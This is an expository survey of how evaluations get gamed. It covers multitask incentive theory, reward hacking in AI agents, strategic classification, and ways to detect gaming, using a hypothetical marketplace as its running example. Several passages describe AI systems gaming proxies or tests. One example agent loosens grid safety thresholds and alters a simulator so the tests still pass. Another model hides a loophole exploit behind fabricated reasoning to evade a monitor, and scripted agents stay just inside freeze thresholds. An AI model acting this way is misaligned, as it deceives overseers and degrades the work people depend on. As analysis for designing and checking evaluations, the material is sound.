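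Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, interprets the distortion number geometrically. One arrow represents how much each activity adds to true value, and another how much it adds to the measure. If the activities have separate, equal costs and risk is ignored, the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows is the share of the ideal surplus that the measure can deliver. In the example where the agent has no motive of its own, the value arrow is (1, 0) and the measure arrow is (1, 2), so the squared cosine is 1/5. This matches the earlier result of 0.1 out of a possible 0.5.

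Budde also shows that the angle alone does not determine the attainable share when doing more of one activity makes another easier or harder. In Budde's example, the activities make each other easier, and the attainable share rises from 1/2 to 3/4 with the same measure. Work and gaming usually make each other harder. In the example above, an overlap of k = 0.25 cuts the attainable share from 1/5 to 1/15, and an overlap of k = 0.5 cuts it to zero. An operator therefore needs to know how agents produce their scores as well as what the score counts.

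The advice to weaken incentives when a measure is distorted comes from models of a single contract. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) adds career concerns and the ratchet effect, in which good results lead to tougher targets later. It finds that more distortion can then make stronger monetary incentives optimal.

### A theorem about neglected dimensions

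Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask theory to AI agents and argue that reward hacking, their term for gaming an evaluation, is inevitable. Their first four axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's total effort is limited. A fifth axiom, about tools, is needed only for a later result.

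Each dimension i has a true weight wᵢ, always above zero, and more effort on it improves quality at a diminishing rate. The agent acts as if its weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation rewards with weight rᵢ
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation leaves out

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour in place of the designer's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and puts in strictly less if every dimension gets some effort. True value is therefore below the best that the same total effort could achieve.

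The proof uses the agent's limited effort budget. The agent maximises its own payoff when the last unit of effort earns the same return in every dimension. Relative to the true weights, the agent's weights are lowest for the unmeasured dimensions. If it put more than the ideal effort into one of these, equalising returns would require more than the ideal effort in every measured dimension and at least the ideal effort in the rest. The total would exceed the budget, so the agent puts no more than the ideal effort into any unmeasured dimension.

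This proof is sound, but it compares the agent's behaviour with an ideal allocation, not with what the agent did before. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent starts by spending 0.5 on each. Suppose also that a reward for the first dimension alone raises the agent's total effort from 1 to 3. With r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 2.4 on the measured dimension and 0.6 on the other. The ideal is 1.5 each, so the theorem holds. But quality improves in both dimensions, and true value, the sum of the two qualities, rises from 1.41 to 2.32, close to the maximum of 2.45 for that total effort. Wang and Huang hold total effort fixed, so their model leaves out the extra effort that a reward can bring.

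The theorem also concerns neglect more than fakery. Every dimension in it has some true value, whereas hiding a complaint has none.

A single score can, in principle, reflect every dimension. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that reports one score covers only one dimension, even if it reads an agent's whole record. But if that score were the correctly weighted sum of all the dimensions, an agent that maximised it would choose the ideal allocation, and Budde's index would be 1. Distortion arises when the score doesn't change with something valuable, or changes in the wrong proportion, however many figures the evaluator reports. It is reasonable to doubt that anyone can build a perfectly weighted score, but not because the evaluator reports only one number.

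### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, D, to predict which dimensions an agent will overdo. D is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight. Two of their claims about D do not follow from their model: that a higher D means more effort if all dimensions turn effort into quality in the same way, and that the agent over-invests in a measured dimension exactly when D is above 1.

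How much effort an agent puts into a dimension depends on the agent's weight for that dimension, not on D. Suppose the true weights are 1 and 4, and the evaluation rewards only the first dimension, with r = 2 and λ = 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1.5 and 2, so D is 1.5 for the first dimension and 0.5 for the second. With square-root returns, an agent splits its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, so 36% goes to the first dimension and 64% to the second, even though the second has the lower D. D still indicates how effort departs from the ideal split, which here is 6% and 94%.

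The threshold of 1 is wrong because the budget is fixed. Doubling all the agent's weights would double every D without changing the agent's behaviour. The agent instead over-invests when D is greater than μ*/μFB, where the multipliers μ* and μFB are the returns on the last unit of effort, measured by the agent's weights and the true weights respectively.

The difference can reverse a prediction. Take three equally important dimensions, the first two rewarded with weights of 9 and 2 and the third unmeasured, again with λ = 0.5. The agent's weights are 5, 1.5 and 0.5. The second dimension has D = 1.5, so Wang and Huang's rule predicts too much effort there, but it receives only 8% of the effort when the ideal is 33%. The first dimension is rewarded so heavily that it draws effort away from the second, and the correct threshold for D is about 3. The rule can also wrongly predict too little effort.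 With two equally important dimensions, one of them rewarded with r = 0.5, the rewarded dimension has D = 0.75 but receives 69% of the effort when the ideal is 50%.

A weaker version of the claim still holds: the dimension with the highest D always gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little, provided the D values differ and every dimension gets some effort. This is enough to support Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy if user satisfaction has the highest D. To tell whether a dimension in between gets too much or too little effort, an operator would also have to work out the multipliers.

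### More tools, less coverage

The fifth axiom is that tools interact. An agent with T tools can use each one well or badly, and can also combine pairs of them well or badly. If a share α of the pairs interact, quality has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. As T grows, evaluation covers a shrinking share of these dimensions unless spending on it grows roughly with the square of T.

With α = 1, ten tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator with three checks per tool would cover 55% of the dimensions with ten tools and 6% with 100. If only one pair in ten interacts, coverage with 100 tools is still about 50%.

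The axiom implies that coverage falls, but not Wang and Huang's further claim that distortion must then grow past any given level. They derive that claim from a steady relation between coverage and distortion, but they earlier prove only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. Counting dimensions also doesn't show how much each one matters. If the 300 checks cover nearly everything of value, neglecting the other 4,750 dimensions does little harm. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, but they report no such experiment.

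### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a simplified proxy can be guaranteed never to rank a worse behaviour above a better one. It calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of available behaviours, one scores higher on the proxy but the other has higher true value.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score is never worth less than a set with a lower one.

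The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also choose how often to clean each room. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, scores 0.6 on this proxy and has a true value of 0.6. Cleaning the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.5 but has a true value of 1.5.

The same thing happens in general because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank behaviours differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction can make that change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies (rules for choosing actions, including random ones) are allowed, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks them exactly as true value does or one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only behaviours close to the proxy's maximum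 doesn't help, since small adjustments are still possible there.

Skalse and colleagues show that when agents choose from a fixed, finite menu of policies, there is a useful unhackable proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this result, which fails if the options all lie on one line, as when they differ only in the amount of a single activity. Any proxy that distinguishes such options ranks them either exactly right or exactly backwards. A marketplace could use a menu by letting sellers choose only among a few standard procedures, if it can enforce them. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but it doesn't give an operator a way to recognise one without knowing the true ranking.

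Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict standard. A proxy is hackable if a harmful change is possible, whether or not an agent would make it. In the effort model, the proxy e + 2g is hackable because an agent could cut e and raise g. But when e and g have separate costs, a stronger reward leads the agent to raise both. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit either the policies available to an agent or how hard it optimises.

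### Limiting the pressure on a flawed proxy

A simple example shows why limited optimisation can help. Suppose an agent is careless on 49% of jobs, does good work on 50% and games the score on 1%. Careless work scores 0 on the proxy, good work scores 1 and gaming scores 2. Good work has a true value of 1, and the other two behaviours have a true value of 0. Optimisation with pressure s multiplies the probability of each behaviour by exp(s × its score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

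| Pressure (s) | Average proxy | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

At first, pressure to raise the score mostly replaces careless work with good work because gaming is rare, but later it mostly replaces good work with gaming. More generally, slight pressure raises true quality if score and quality are positively correlated across the agent's ordinary behaviour.

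In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". An agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment or the designer's wishes, and is penalized for moving away from them. If a proxy can carry any information about those wishes, however little, there is a proxy and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than the starting policies. The only other condition is that some of the starting policies may be better than others. The theorem doesn't show that any particular flawed proxy is useful, or how to find the right pressure.

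Marklund and colleagues also warn that, under their conditions, unlimited optimisation by a very capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the agent's objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The designer must in effect identify a safe outcome and many fallbacks, since any given outcome may be unattainable. For their main theorem, they assume that the agent learns nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but an agent that generalised well across groups might need much less information.

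In their example, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent would do little harm, but a very capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Wang and Huang conjecture a similar turning point, beyond which an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing more of it, but they have only a partial argument.

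Penalising an agent for departing from its starting policy does not always prevent gaming. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the usual penalty, which measures how much the probabilities of the agent's actions change. If the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors, the agent can raise its average score without limit by making those errors slightly more common. The penalty stays close to zero, and true quality can remain no better than at the start. But if large errors are extremely rare and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty lets quality rise.

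Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked like the safer kind. They also note that a score with fixed upper and lower limits rules out the extreme case. SWARM's p has such limits. But the guarantee that quality rises still requires errors that are unrelated to quality. An agent that takes time from its work to game the score violates this condition, because the error grows as quality falls.

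## How is gaming told apart from real improvement?

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules that people adapt to. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), agents in the field's classical models change their observable features but never the quality behind them. Early research therefore had little need to separate gaming from real improvement. Later models let agents do both, which requires a definition of each.

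### A causal definition

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) treats an agent's response to a score as an intervention, in which the agent sets some of its own features to new values. The intervention is gaming if it changes the classification (here, the score) but not the true label (here, true quality), and improvement if it changes both.

Suppose the operator of the address-cleaning marketplace records how many addresses a seller checked against postal records and how many complaints the buyer made. In past data, both numbers might predict the list's accuracy equally well, but checking affects accuracy, while complaints result from errors in the list. A seller who checks more addresses finds more errors, so the list becomes more accurate and the buyer complains less. A seller who hides the complaint form also gets fewer complaints, but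 the list stays the same.

Miller and colleagues give the example of an employer who screens programmers by their open-source contributions. Applicants may respond by contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, and gaming if it teaches them nothing and skilled people simply tend to contribute more.

To judge a whole scoring rule f, they define the improvement it causes as

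I(f) = E[Y after agents respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is true quality and E is the average over agents. The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. The baseline is what the same agents would have delivered without responding to the rule, so a better postal database released in the same month does not count in the rule's favour. The average can hide a mixture. If 60 sellers improve by 2 and 40 get worse by 1, I(f) is 0.8, even though 40% of the sellers do worse work. Miller and colleagues therefore also define the quantity for individuals with given features.

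A score can improve quality even if it measures only an effect of quality and none of its causes, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose each unit of checking adds a unit of accuracy, and the score counts only how clean the complaint record looks. A seller can check more, clean up the record directly, or do both. Their cost formula includes an interaction term, C₁₂, which plays the same role as the overlap k in the earlier effort model. In a version where every seller raises the score by 1, the operator always sees that same rise, but quality changes by −C₁₂. Quality rises by 0.5 if checking makes a clean record easier to achieve (C₁₂ = −0.5), stays the same if neither activity affects how hard the other is (C₁₂ = 0), and falls by 0.5 if the two compete for time (C₁₂ = 0.5).

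### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement can also work out the direction of cause and effect. Their proof starts with a graph that shows which variables have a direct link but not which way each arrow points. It imagines a tool that takes data and a set of costs, and either returns a scoring rule that encourages improvement or reports that no such rule exists. For each linked pair, A and B, the steps are:

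1. Treat B as the quality to improve.
2. Let agents change A for free, and make every other change too expensive to be worthwhile.
3. Ask the tool for a scoring rule that improves B.
4. If the tool returns a rule, changing A must affect B, so the arrow runs from A to B. If the tool reports that no rule exists, the arrow runs from B to A.

One request per link is enough to find the direction of every arrow in the graph. The proof assumes that, for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. This assumption can fail, for example, when a cause makes the effect more variable without changing its average.

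Past records alone generally cannot show what causes what, so a tool for telling gaming from improvement must use information that the records lack. An operator could get this information from an experiment, such as requiring a random half of sellers to check more addresses and then comparing the accuracy of their lists with that of the other sellers' lists. Miller and colleagues stress that their theorem does not show the task to be computationally hard.

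The theorem applies to methods that work every time. An operator may still guess a good rule, but intuition is unreliable. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

### Which kinds of effort a score can encourage

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out which kinds of effort a score can bring about when the operator knows how effort produces each observable. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and the operator sees only the observables that these actions raise. In their example, a student's grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark.

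Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. Studying raises each mark more slowly, but if the two marks count equally, an hour of it adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as each mark counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

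If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and have 12 minutes to spare. No choice of weights could then make studying the best option. In general, a score can induce an agent to put all its effort into one action only if no mix of actions matches that action on every observable with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this condition is also sufficient, and that if any rule works in which better observables never lower the score, a weighted sum works too. The agent's total budget affects which weights are right, but not whether suitable weights exist.

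SWARM's raw score is already a weighted sum of its terms, so whether it can induce careful work depends mainly on how much effort agents need to fake the observables. Careful work improves task progress, rework, the verifier's verdict and engagement together. If faking each of the four separately takes 20% of the effort of doing the job, faking them all takes 80%, and no weights will induce careful work. At 30% each, faking them all takes 120%, and suitable weights exist. A trick that improves two observables at once, such as settling disputes in private messages, lowers the total effort of faking. An operator therefore benefits from adding observables that real work improves anyway but that agents must fake separately.

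Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator must know which actions affect which observables, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is causal knowledge. Agents may also lack this knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to agents who do not fully understand the scoring rule or what their effort will achieve. A seller who doesn't know that checking reduces complaints may hide the form even when checking would benefit them more.

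### Pass marks and who pays for them

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to admit a seller to the marketplace, so an agent needs to do only enough to pass. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) study an evaluator who chooses a set of criteria and accepts anyone who meets at least one. Each agent takes the easiest route available to it, which may or may not make it truly qualified.

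A marketplace might accept sellers who either pass a quiz or complete a month of supervised jobs. Suppose one seller would game the quiz by memorising the answers, because that takes less effort than the supervised month. If the marketplace drops the quiz, that seller completes the month and becomes competent. Ahmadi and colleagues' algorithm starts with all the possible criteria, removes any that an agent would game, and repeats this until nobody games. They prove that no other set of criteria that nobody games produces a larger number of qualified agents.

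But the algorithm can exclude people who would really improve. Another seller might learn the trade by studying for the quiz but be unable to spare a month. An operator might accept a few sellers who game the score to keep this one, but choosing the best criteria then becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

With a numerical score, the evaluator can instead raise the pass mark. Suppose sellers are qualified if they score 10 or more without gaming, and admission is worth gaming for up to 3 extra points. A pass mark of 13 then lets in every qualified seller and keeps out every unqualified one, but qualified sellers who start below 13 have to game to get in. Ahmadi and colleagues note that this solution can also miss a chance to encourage improvement.

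*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies how a firm should set its score threshold when agents can choose between manipulation and improvement. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. Suppose passing is worth 1 to an agent. Manipulation costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 2 points, with every amount equally likely. Improvement costs 0.4 and adds at least 2 points.

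A seller half a point below the threshold has a 75% chance of passing by manipulating its score, for an expected gain of 0.65. Improving guarantees a pass but yields only 0.60, so the seller manipulates. A seller 1.5 points below the threshold has only a 25% chance of passing by manipulation, for an expected gain of 0.15, so it improves. If the firm raises the threshold by 1 point, the first seller improves too. But a qualified seller who was half a point above the old threshold is now half a point below the new one and has to manipulate to pass.

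Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that the same pattern holds more generally, under certain assumptions about costs and the spread of scores. A firm that anticipates strategic behaviour sets a higher threshold than one that does not, and faces less manipulation by unqualified agents but more by qualified ones, who bear what earlier researchers called a "social burden". Both groups also improve more if the cost of improvement is low enough, but if it is too high, agents only manipulate.

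To satisfy a fairness rule that requires equal acceptance rates, a firm might lower the threshold for a disadvantaged group and raise it for an advantaged one. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, this can increase manipulation by unqualified members of the disadvantaged group. It can also reduce improvement in that group, because the lower threshold gives its members less reason to improve.

Repeated scoring can favour improvement over gaming. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvement carries over to later rounds, but agents have to game afresh each round. In this model, the evaluator can induce a wider range of desirable behaviour. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares agents that never game with agents that never improve, both facing a series of classifiers. In its simulations, never gaming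 does best among random mixtures of strategies.

### Measuring how much of a gain is real

To put a number on gaming, an operator can work out how much the score should have risen given the change in true quality, and compare this with how much it did rise. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, call the difference the regret gap:

regret gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true quality

The constant α is the covariance of proxy and quality divided by the variance of quality, both measured during a calibration period before gaming began. It is the number of score points that corresponded to one unit of quality in that period.

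Suppose the marketplace operator has experts check a sample of lists before the score affects anyone's pay. They find that 80% of addresses are correct on average, and that the score, out of 100, is 0.8 points higher for each extra percentage point of correct addresses, so α = 0.8. The operator then starts paying by score, and six months later the average score has risen from 62 to 74. The table shows what this 12-point gain could mean.

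| Correct addresses in the new sample | Score gain explained by quality | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12 | 0 |
| 85% | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 0 | 12 |
| 75% | −4 | 16 |

The score data are the same in every row, so the operator can learn which row applies only from the new expert check. If the experts find that 85% of addresses are correct, about a third of the gain is real.

Even that improvement may have another cause. Suppose the quality of a comparison group of sellers, whose pay does not depend on the score, improved by 3 percentage points over the same period, and their scores rose by 2.4 points. The incentive then raised quality by only 2 percentage points, which explains 1.6 of the remaining 9.6 score points. The regret gap is still 8, but only a sixth of the score gain that the incentive caused reflects real improvement.

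Sahoo and Shenk calculated the regret gap for Qwen3-8B, an open language model that they trained to answer legal questions, rewarding it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. The gap fluctuated, at times approaching 2, and ended at 1.097. On 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the trained model usually gave no final answer. This was a single training run, and a length limit may have cut off many of the answers.

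The experiment also shows why calibration has to come before training on the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk estimated α from the first 10% of training, assuming that proxy and quality still moved together. But the model was already training on the proxy. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, all within the calibration period, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% as the proxy rose. An α estimated from such data already reflects gaming, so the gap calculated from it is hard to interpret.

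Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose two other measures for systems in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. One, the Price of Gaming, is the share of welfare lost to gaming. If 90% of addresses would be correct without gaming and 81% are correct with it, the Price of Gaming is 10%.

Kim and colleagues' manipulability index divides the largest rise in the metric that one participant can achieve by the sum of the accompanying gain in welfare and a small constant that prevents division by zero. They show that an index of zero rules out gaming. But it also rules out raising the metric through improvement, so even a metric that matched welfare perfectly would have an index near 1 if participants could still improve.

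All these measures require true quality to be measured, as does Ahmadi and colleagues' method for an evaluator that does not know in advance who will game which criterion. The evaluator tests whether accepted agents are qualified and drops any criterion that an unqualified agent has used. With ten possible criteria, about 1,060 sampled agents are enough for a 95% chance that at most 5% of agents are accepted without being qualified. The same guarantee keeps the share of agents who are both accepted and qualified within 5 percentage points of the best possible without gaming.

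### Correcting a score that is too low

Suppose a seller cleans every address correctly, but the buyer mistakenly returns the job for rework and the verifier wrongly rejects it. With one rework and one rejection on record, SWARM gives the job p = 0.69. The seller gets both entries removed, and p rises to 0.83. Because true quality has not changed, this counts as gaming under Miller and colleagues' definition, and the regret gap would count the whole rise as unearned, even though the score is now more accurate.

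In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) look at the decision as well as the behaviour. They call it gaming when a change in behaviour gets someone wrongly accepted after a correct rejection. If the original rejection was wrong and the change leads to a correct acceptance, they call it "strategic error correction". A change therefore counts as gaming only if it improves the score without making the person truly more eligible or the score more accurate.

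An operator can apply the same test to a score by checking whether its error shrinks. The careful seller's job was beneficial, so its true value on the scale of p is 1, and removing the false entries cuts the error from 0.31 to 0.17. The idle seller's job was harmful, so its true value is 0, and raising its score from 0.50 to 0.76 increased the error by the same amount, 0.26. This test also requires measuring the true quality of each job.

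The errors a score already makes give some idea of whether a rise in scores is correcting wrong rejections or is due to gaming. If the score wrongly rejects many good sellers but accepts few bad ones, there is a lot of room for correction. If it does the opposite, gaming is more likely. Suppose 60 of 100 rejected sellers are good, and all 100 tidy up their records and get in. The number of wrong decisions falls from 60 to 40. But the score no longer distinguishes good sellers from bad ones in this group, and all of them have put effort into their records.

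Cofone and Strandburg argue that accurate proxies are usually hard to game because their accuracy tends to rest on a causal link that people cannot easily break. A charity that wants committed staff could require five years of volunteering for ten hours a week. Few uncommitted people would do that to get a job, whereas many would volunteer for ten hours once. The exception is a proxy whose accuracy rests on an incidental link. Police may be able to identify a gang's members almost perfectly by who visits its hideout, until the gang learns that they are watching and moves elsewhere. An operator cannot tell from past accuracy alone which kind of link a score relies on. The relation between broad money and incomes also looked stable before the Bank of England relied on it.

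### Mixed changes and moral judgement

The causal definition treats true quality as a single quantity, but a change in behaviour can improve one aspect of the work and worsen another. Suppose a seller cuts delivery time from four days to one, but the share of correct addresses falls from 95% to 90%. If a day saved is worth one percentage point of accuracy, quality falls by two points and the change is gaming. If a day is worth two points, quality rises by one point and the change is an improvement. Causal experiments can't determine which weight is right, and buyers may disagree. The operator can at least set the weights before seeing the results and report each aspect separately.

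Sahoo and Shenk's measure of correctness shows how much the choice of measure matters. It gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Before training, the model answered 50% of the 320 questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 7.2% correctly and 3.7% wrongly, for an average of about 0.04. By this measure quality barely fell, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as far fewer right ones. The loss is much larger for a client who needs an answer, though a client who would act on a wrong answer may be better off with none.

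The word "gaming" also suggests wrongdoing, which is not part of the causal definition. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people usually judge good and bad behaviour from the perspective of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that users can have a legitimate interest in controlling how an algorithm treats them, whether or not their behaviour counts as gaming. The qualified sellers who have to game a raised pass mark do so because they would otherwise be wrongly rejected.

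Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a child welfare tool that uses a family's history with public services, including food stamps and public housing, to assess risk to children. Eubanks argues that this could lead families to avoid help for fear of a high risk score. A family that gives up food stamps for this reason lowers its score without making its children safer, so it is gaming by the causal definition. But the family has deceived nobody, and its children may have less to eat.

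## Can gaming be detected from the observables alone?

Measures such as the regret gap work only if somebody checks true quality. Those checks cost money, so an operator would rather spot gaming in the records it already keeps. The strongest case that this is possible comes from Aiersilan and Savitt's experiment on the simulated agent that repeatedly optimised itself to cut costs.

Over 20 epochs (rounds of the simulation) and 579 interactions, this agent cut its cost per interaction by 98%. It went through phases that Aiersilan and Savitt call farming, drifting and degraded. Its acceptance rate and benchmark pass rate satisfied every pass-or-fail check throughout. But four continuous metrics showed the decline: the trend in measured toxicity, the quality gap, the variance of quality and the shift in its distribution.

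These metrics worked because the decline in quality still showed in the observables. SWARM calculates the metrics from p, and p from the observables, so they could worsen only if the agent's observables had worsened. Suppose a check passes any job with p of at least 0.5, and an agent lets p for all its jobs slide from 0.80 to 0.55. Its pass rate stays at 100%, but its measured toxicity rises from 0.20 to 0.45, because the agent has gamed the pass mark and not p itself.

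An agent that inflates the observables themselves leaves no such trace. When the idle seller hid a rework and a rejection and charmed the buyer, its measured toxicity fell from 0.50 to 0.24, so a continuous metric would record an improvement. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that soft metrics can detect "proxy gaming", but their experiment supports this only for agents that exploit a cut-off.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can be present from the beginning. Trends can also fail to reveal this kind of gaming, because if a seller has delivered poor work since its first job, the operator has no better period to compare it with.

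### Staying just inside a threshold

Agents that know a cut-off can aim to stay on the permitted side of it. SWARM includes scripted "threshold dancers" that adjust their behaviour until their score is just good enough to avoid a freeze. In one scenario, three of them shared a market with two honest agents and three cautious ones that copied how their partners treated them. Welfare reached 354.80, the highest of the seven scenarios, and measured toxicity was 0.353. Every run failed the success criteria because toxicity was too high.

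Aiersilan and Savitt take this as evidence that agents can exploit a fixed threshold while continuous metrics reveal the risk. However, their discussion puts the freeze threshold near 0.35, while their table of scenarios sets it at 0.80. To reach a measured toxicity of 0.80, an agent's typical raw score would have to be about −0.69 on a scale from −1 to +1. In a separate test of the freeze, thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 produced identical toxicity and welfare, so a limit that high may have had no effect. The 0.353 figure is also a market-wide average, so it doesn't show how close the dancers came to any limit.

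A real threshold of 0.35 would still be easy to exploit, because the freeze depends on an agent's recent average. Suppose a seller's careful jobs have a measured toxicity of 0.19 and the jobs it skips have 0.50. If it skips five jobs in every ten, its average is 0.345 and it never triggers the freeze. One of SWARM's adversarial agents similarly does good work after a freeze just long enough to restore its score.

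This behaviour can leave a cluster of averages just inside the limit, which is suspicious because honest sellers' averages should vary smoothly around it. False pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit in the same way. A seller that knows about this test can aim for 0.30 and vary its results, but it then has to skip fewer jobs. The operator can also replace the freeze with a charge that rises steadily with toxicity, so that there is no threshold to stay under. Neither the test nor the charge helps if the seller can falsify the toxicity figure.

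### A limit on every detector

How well any detector can tell good work from bad depends on how much their records differ. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) state this as an inequality in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They study an AI agent that rewrites its own code and tests, and a gate that accepts or rejects each new version based on evidence the agent can see. The same argument applies to a marketplace operator judging jobs from its records.

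Let A be the set of all records that the gate accepts. A good job produces a record in A with probability P₊(A), and a bad job does so with probability P₋(A). The rate of false rejections, α, and the rate of false acceptances, β, are then

α = 1 − P₊(A)

β = P₋(A)

Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad jobs assign to any one set of records. The expression in square brackets is one such difference, so it can't be larger than TV. Therefore

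α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if good and bad jobs produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. With TV = 0.2, the gate's two error rates add up to at least 0.8, compared with 1 for a coin toss, so at least one of them is 0.4 or higher. Randomising the gate doesn't lower this minimum, because a randomised gate's error rates are averages of those of fixed gates.

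Suppose 80% of good jobs and 60% of bad ones have a clean record, and the operator knows nothing else about them. TV is 0.2. A gate that accepts only clean records rejects 20% of the good jobs and accepts 60% of the bad ones. These error rates sum to 0.8, the lowest total any gate can achieve. If bad sellers then learn to hide complaints until 78% of their jobs look clean, they damage the evidence a detector would need. TV drops to 0.02, and the error rates of any gate sum to at least 0.98.

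The inequality applies to one body of evidence at a time, and more evidence can help a lot. Suppose each seller does either only good jobs or only bad ones, and the operator judges each seller by 25 independent jobs. If good jobs produce clean records 80% of the time and bad jobs 60% of the time, a rule that accepts sellers with at least 18 clean records rejects about 11% of good sellers and accepts about 15% of bad ones. If the rates are 80% and 78%, the two error rates add up to about 90% even under the best rule for 25 jobs.

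Guo and colleagues stress that their result is conditional. Visible evidence can still be informative, since TV may be close to 1 in a particular market. The operator has to estimate TV separately, from a sample of jobs already known to be good or bad, and the estimate goes out of date when agents change their behaviour. An additional signal helps only if it makes good and bad cases easier to tell apart.

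Low error rates also don't guarantee that most flagged agents are gaming the score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers game it, and a detector misclassifies 10% of the gamers and 10% of the honest sellers. It flags 45 gamers and 95 honest sellers. The list is useful for choosing which sellers to inspect, but it is a poor basis for freezing accounts because most of the sellers on it are honest.

### Signals that contradict one another

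The operator can often separate more cases by looking at the observables individually, because very different records can produce the same score. For example, a seller with task progress of 0.8, one round of rework, no rejections and engagement of 0.7 gets p = 0.76, the same as the idle seller with a clean record. But only the idle seller combines very high engagement with no task progress.

In SWARM this contradiction would expose deceptive agents, because their script leaves task progress near zero. But a real seller could mark the job as finished, and the operator would then need another record that is hard to reconcile with the claim, such as a log showing that the seller's program opened only a tenth of the addresses. A seller who knows about the log can open every address without checking any of them, though this takes some extra effort.

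The same idea applies to an AI agent's written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies cases in which a model exploits a loophole but writes plausible, fabricated reasoning that hides it, so a monitor that reads only this text can miss the exploit. The paper proposes measuring reasoning effort, since a shortcut can make an answer much easier to reach than the written argument suggests. If the measurement affected its reward, an agent might learn to do needless work before giving the same answer.

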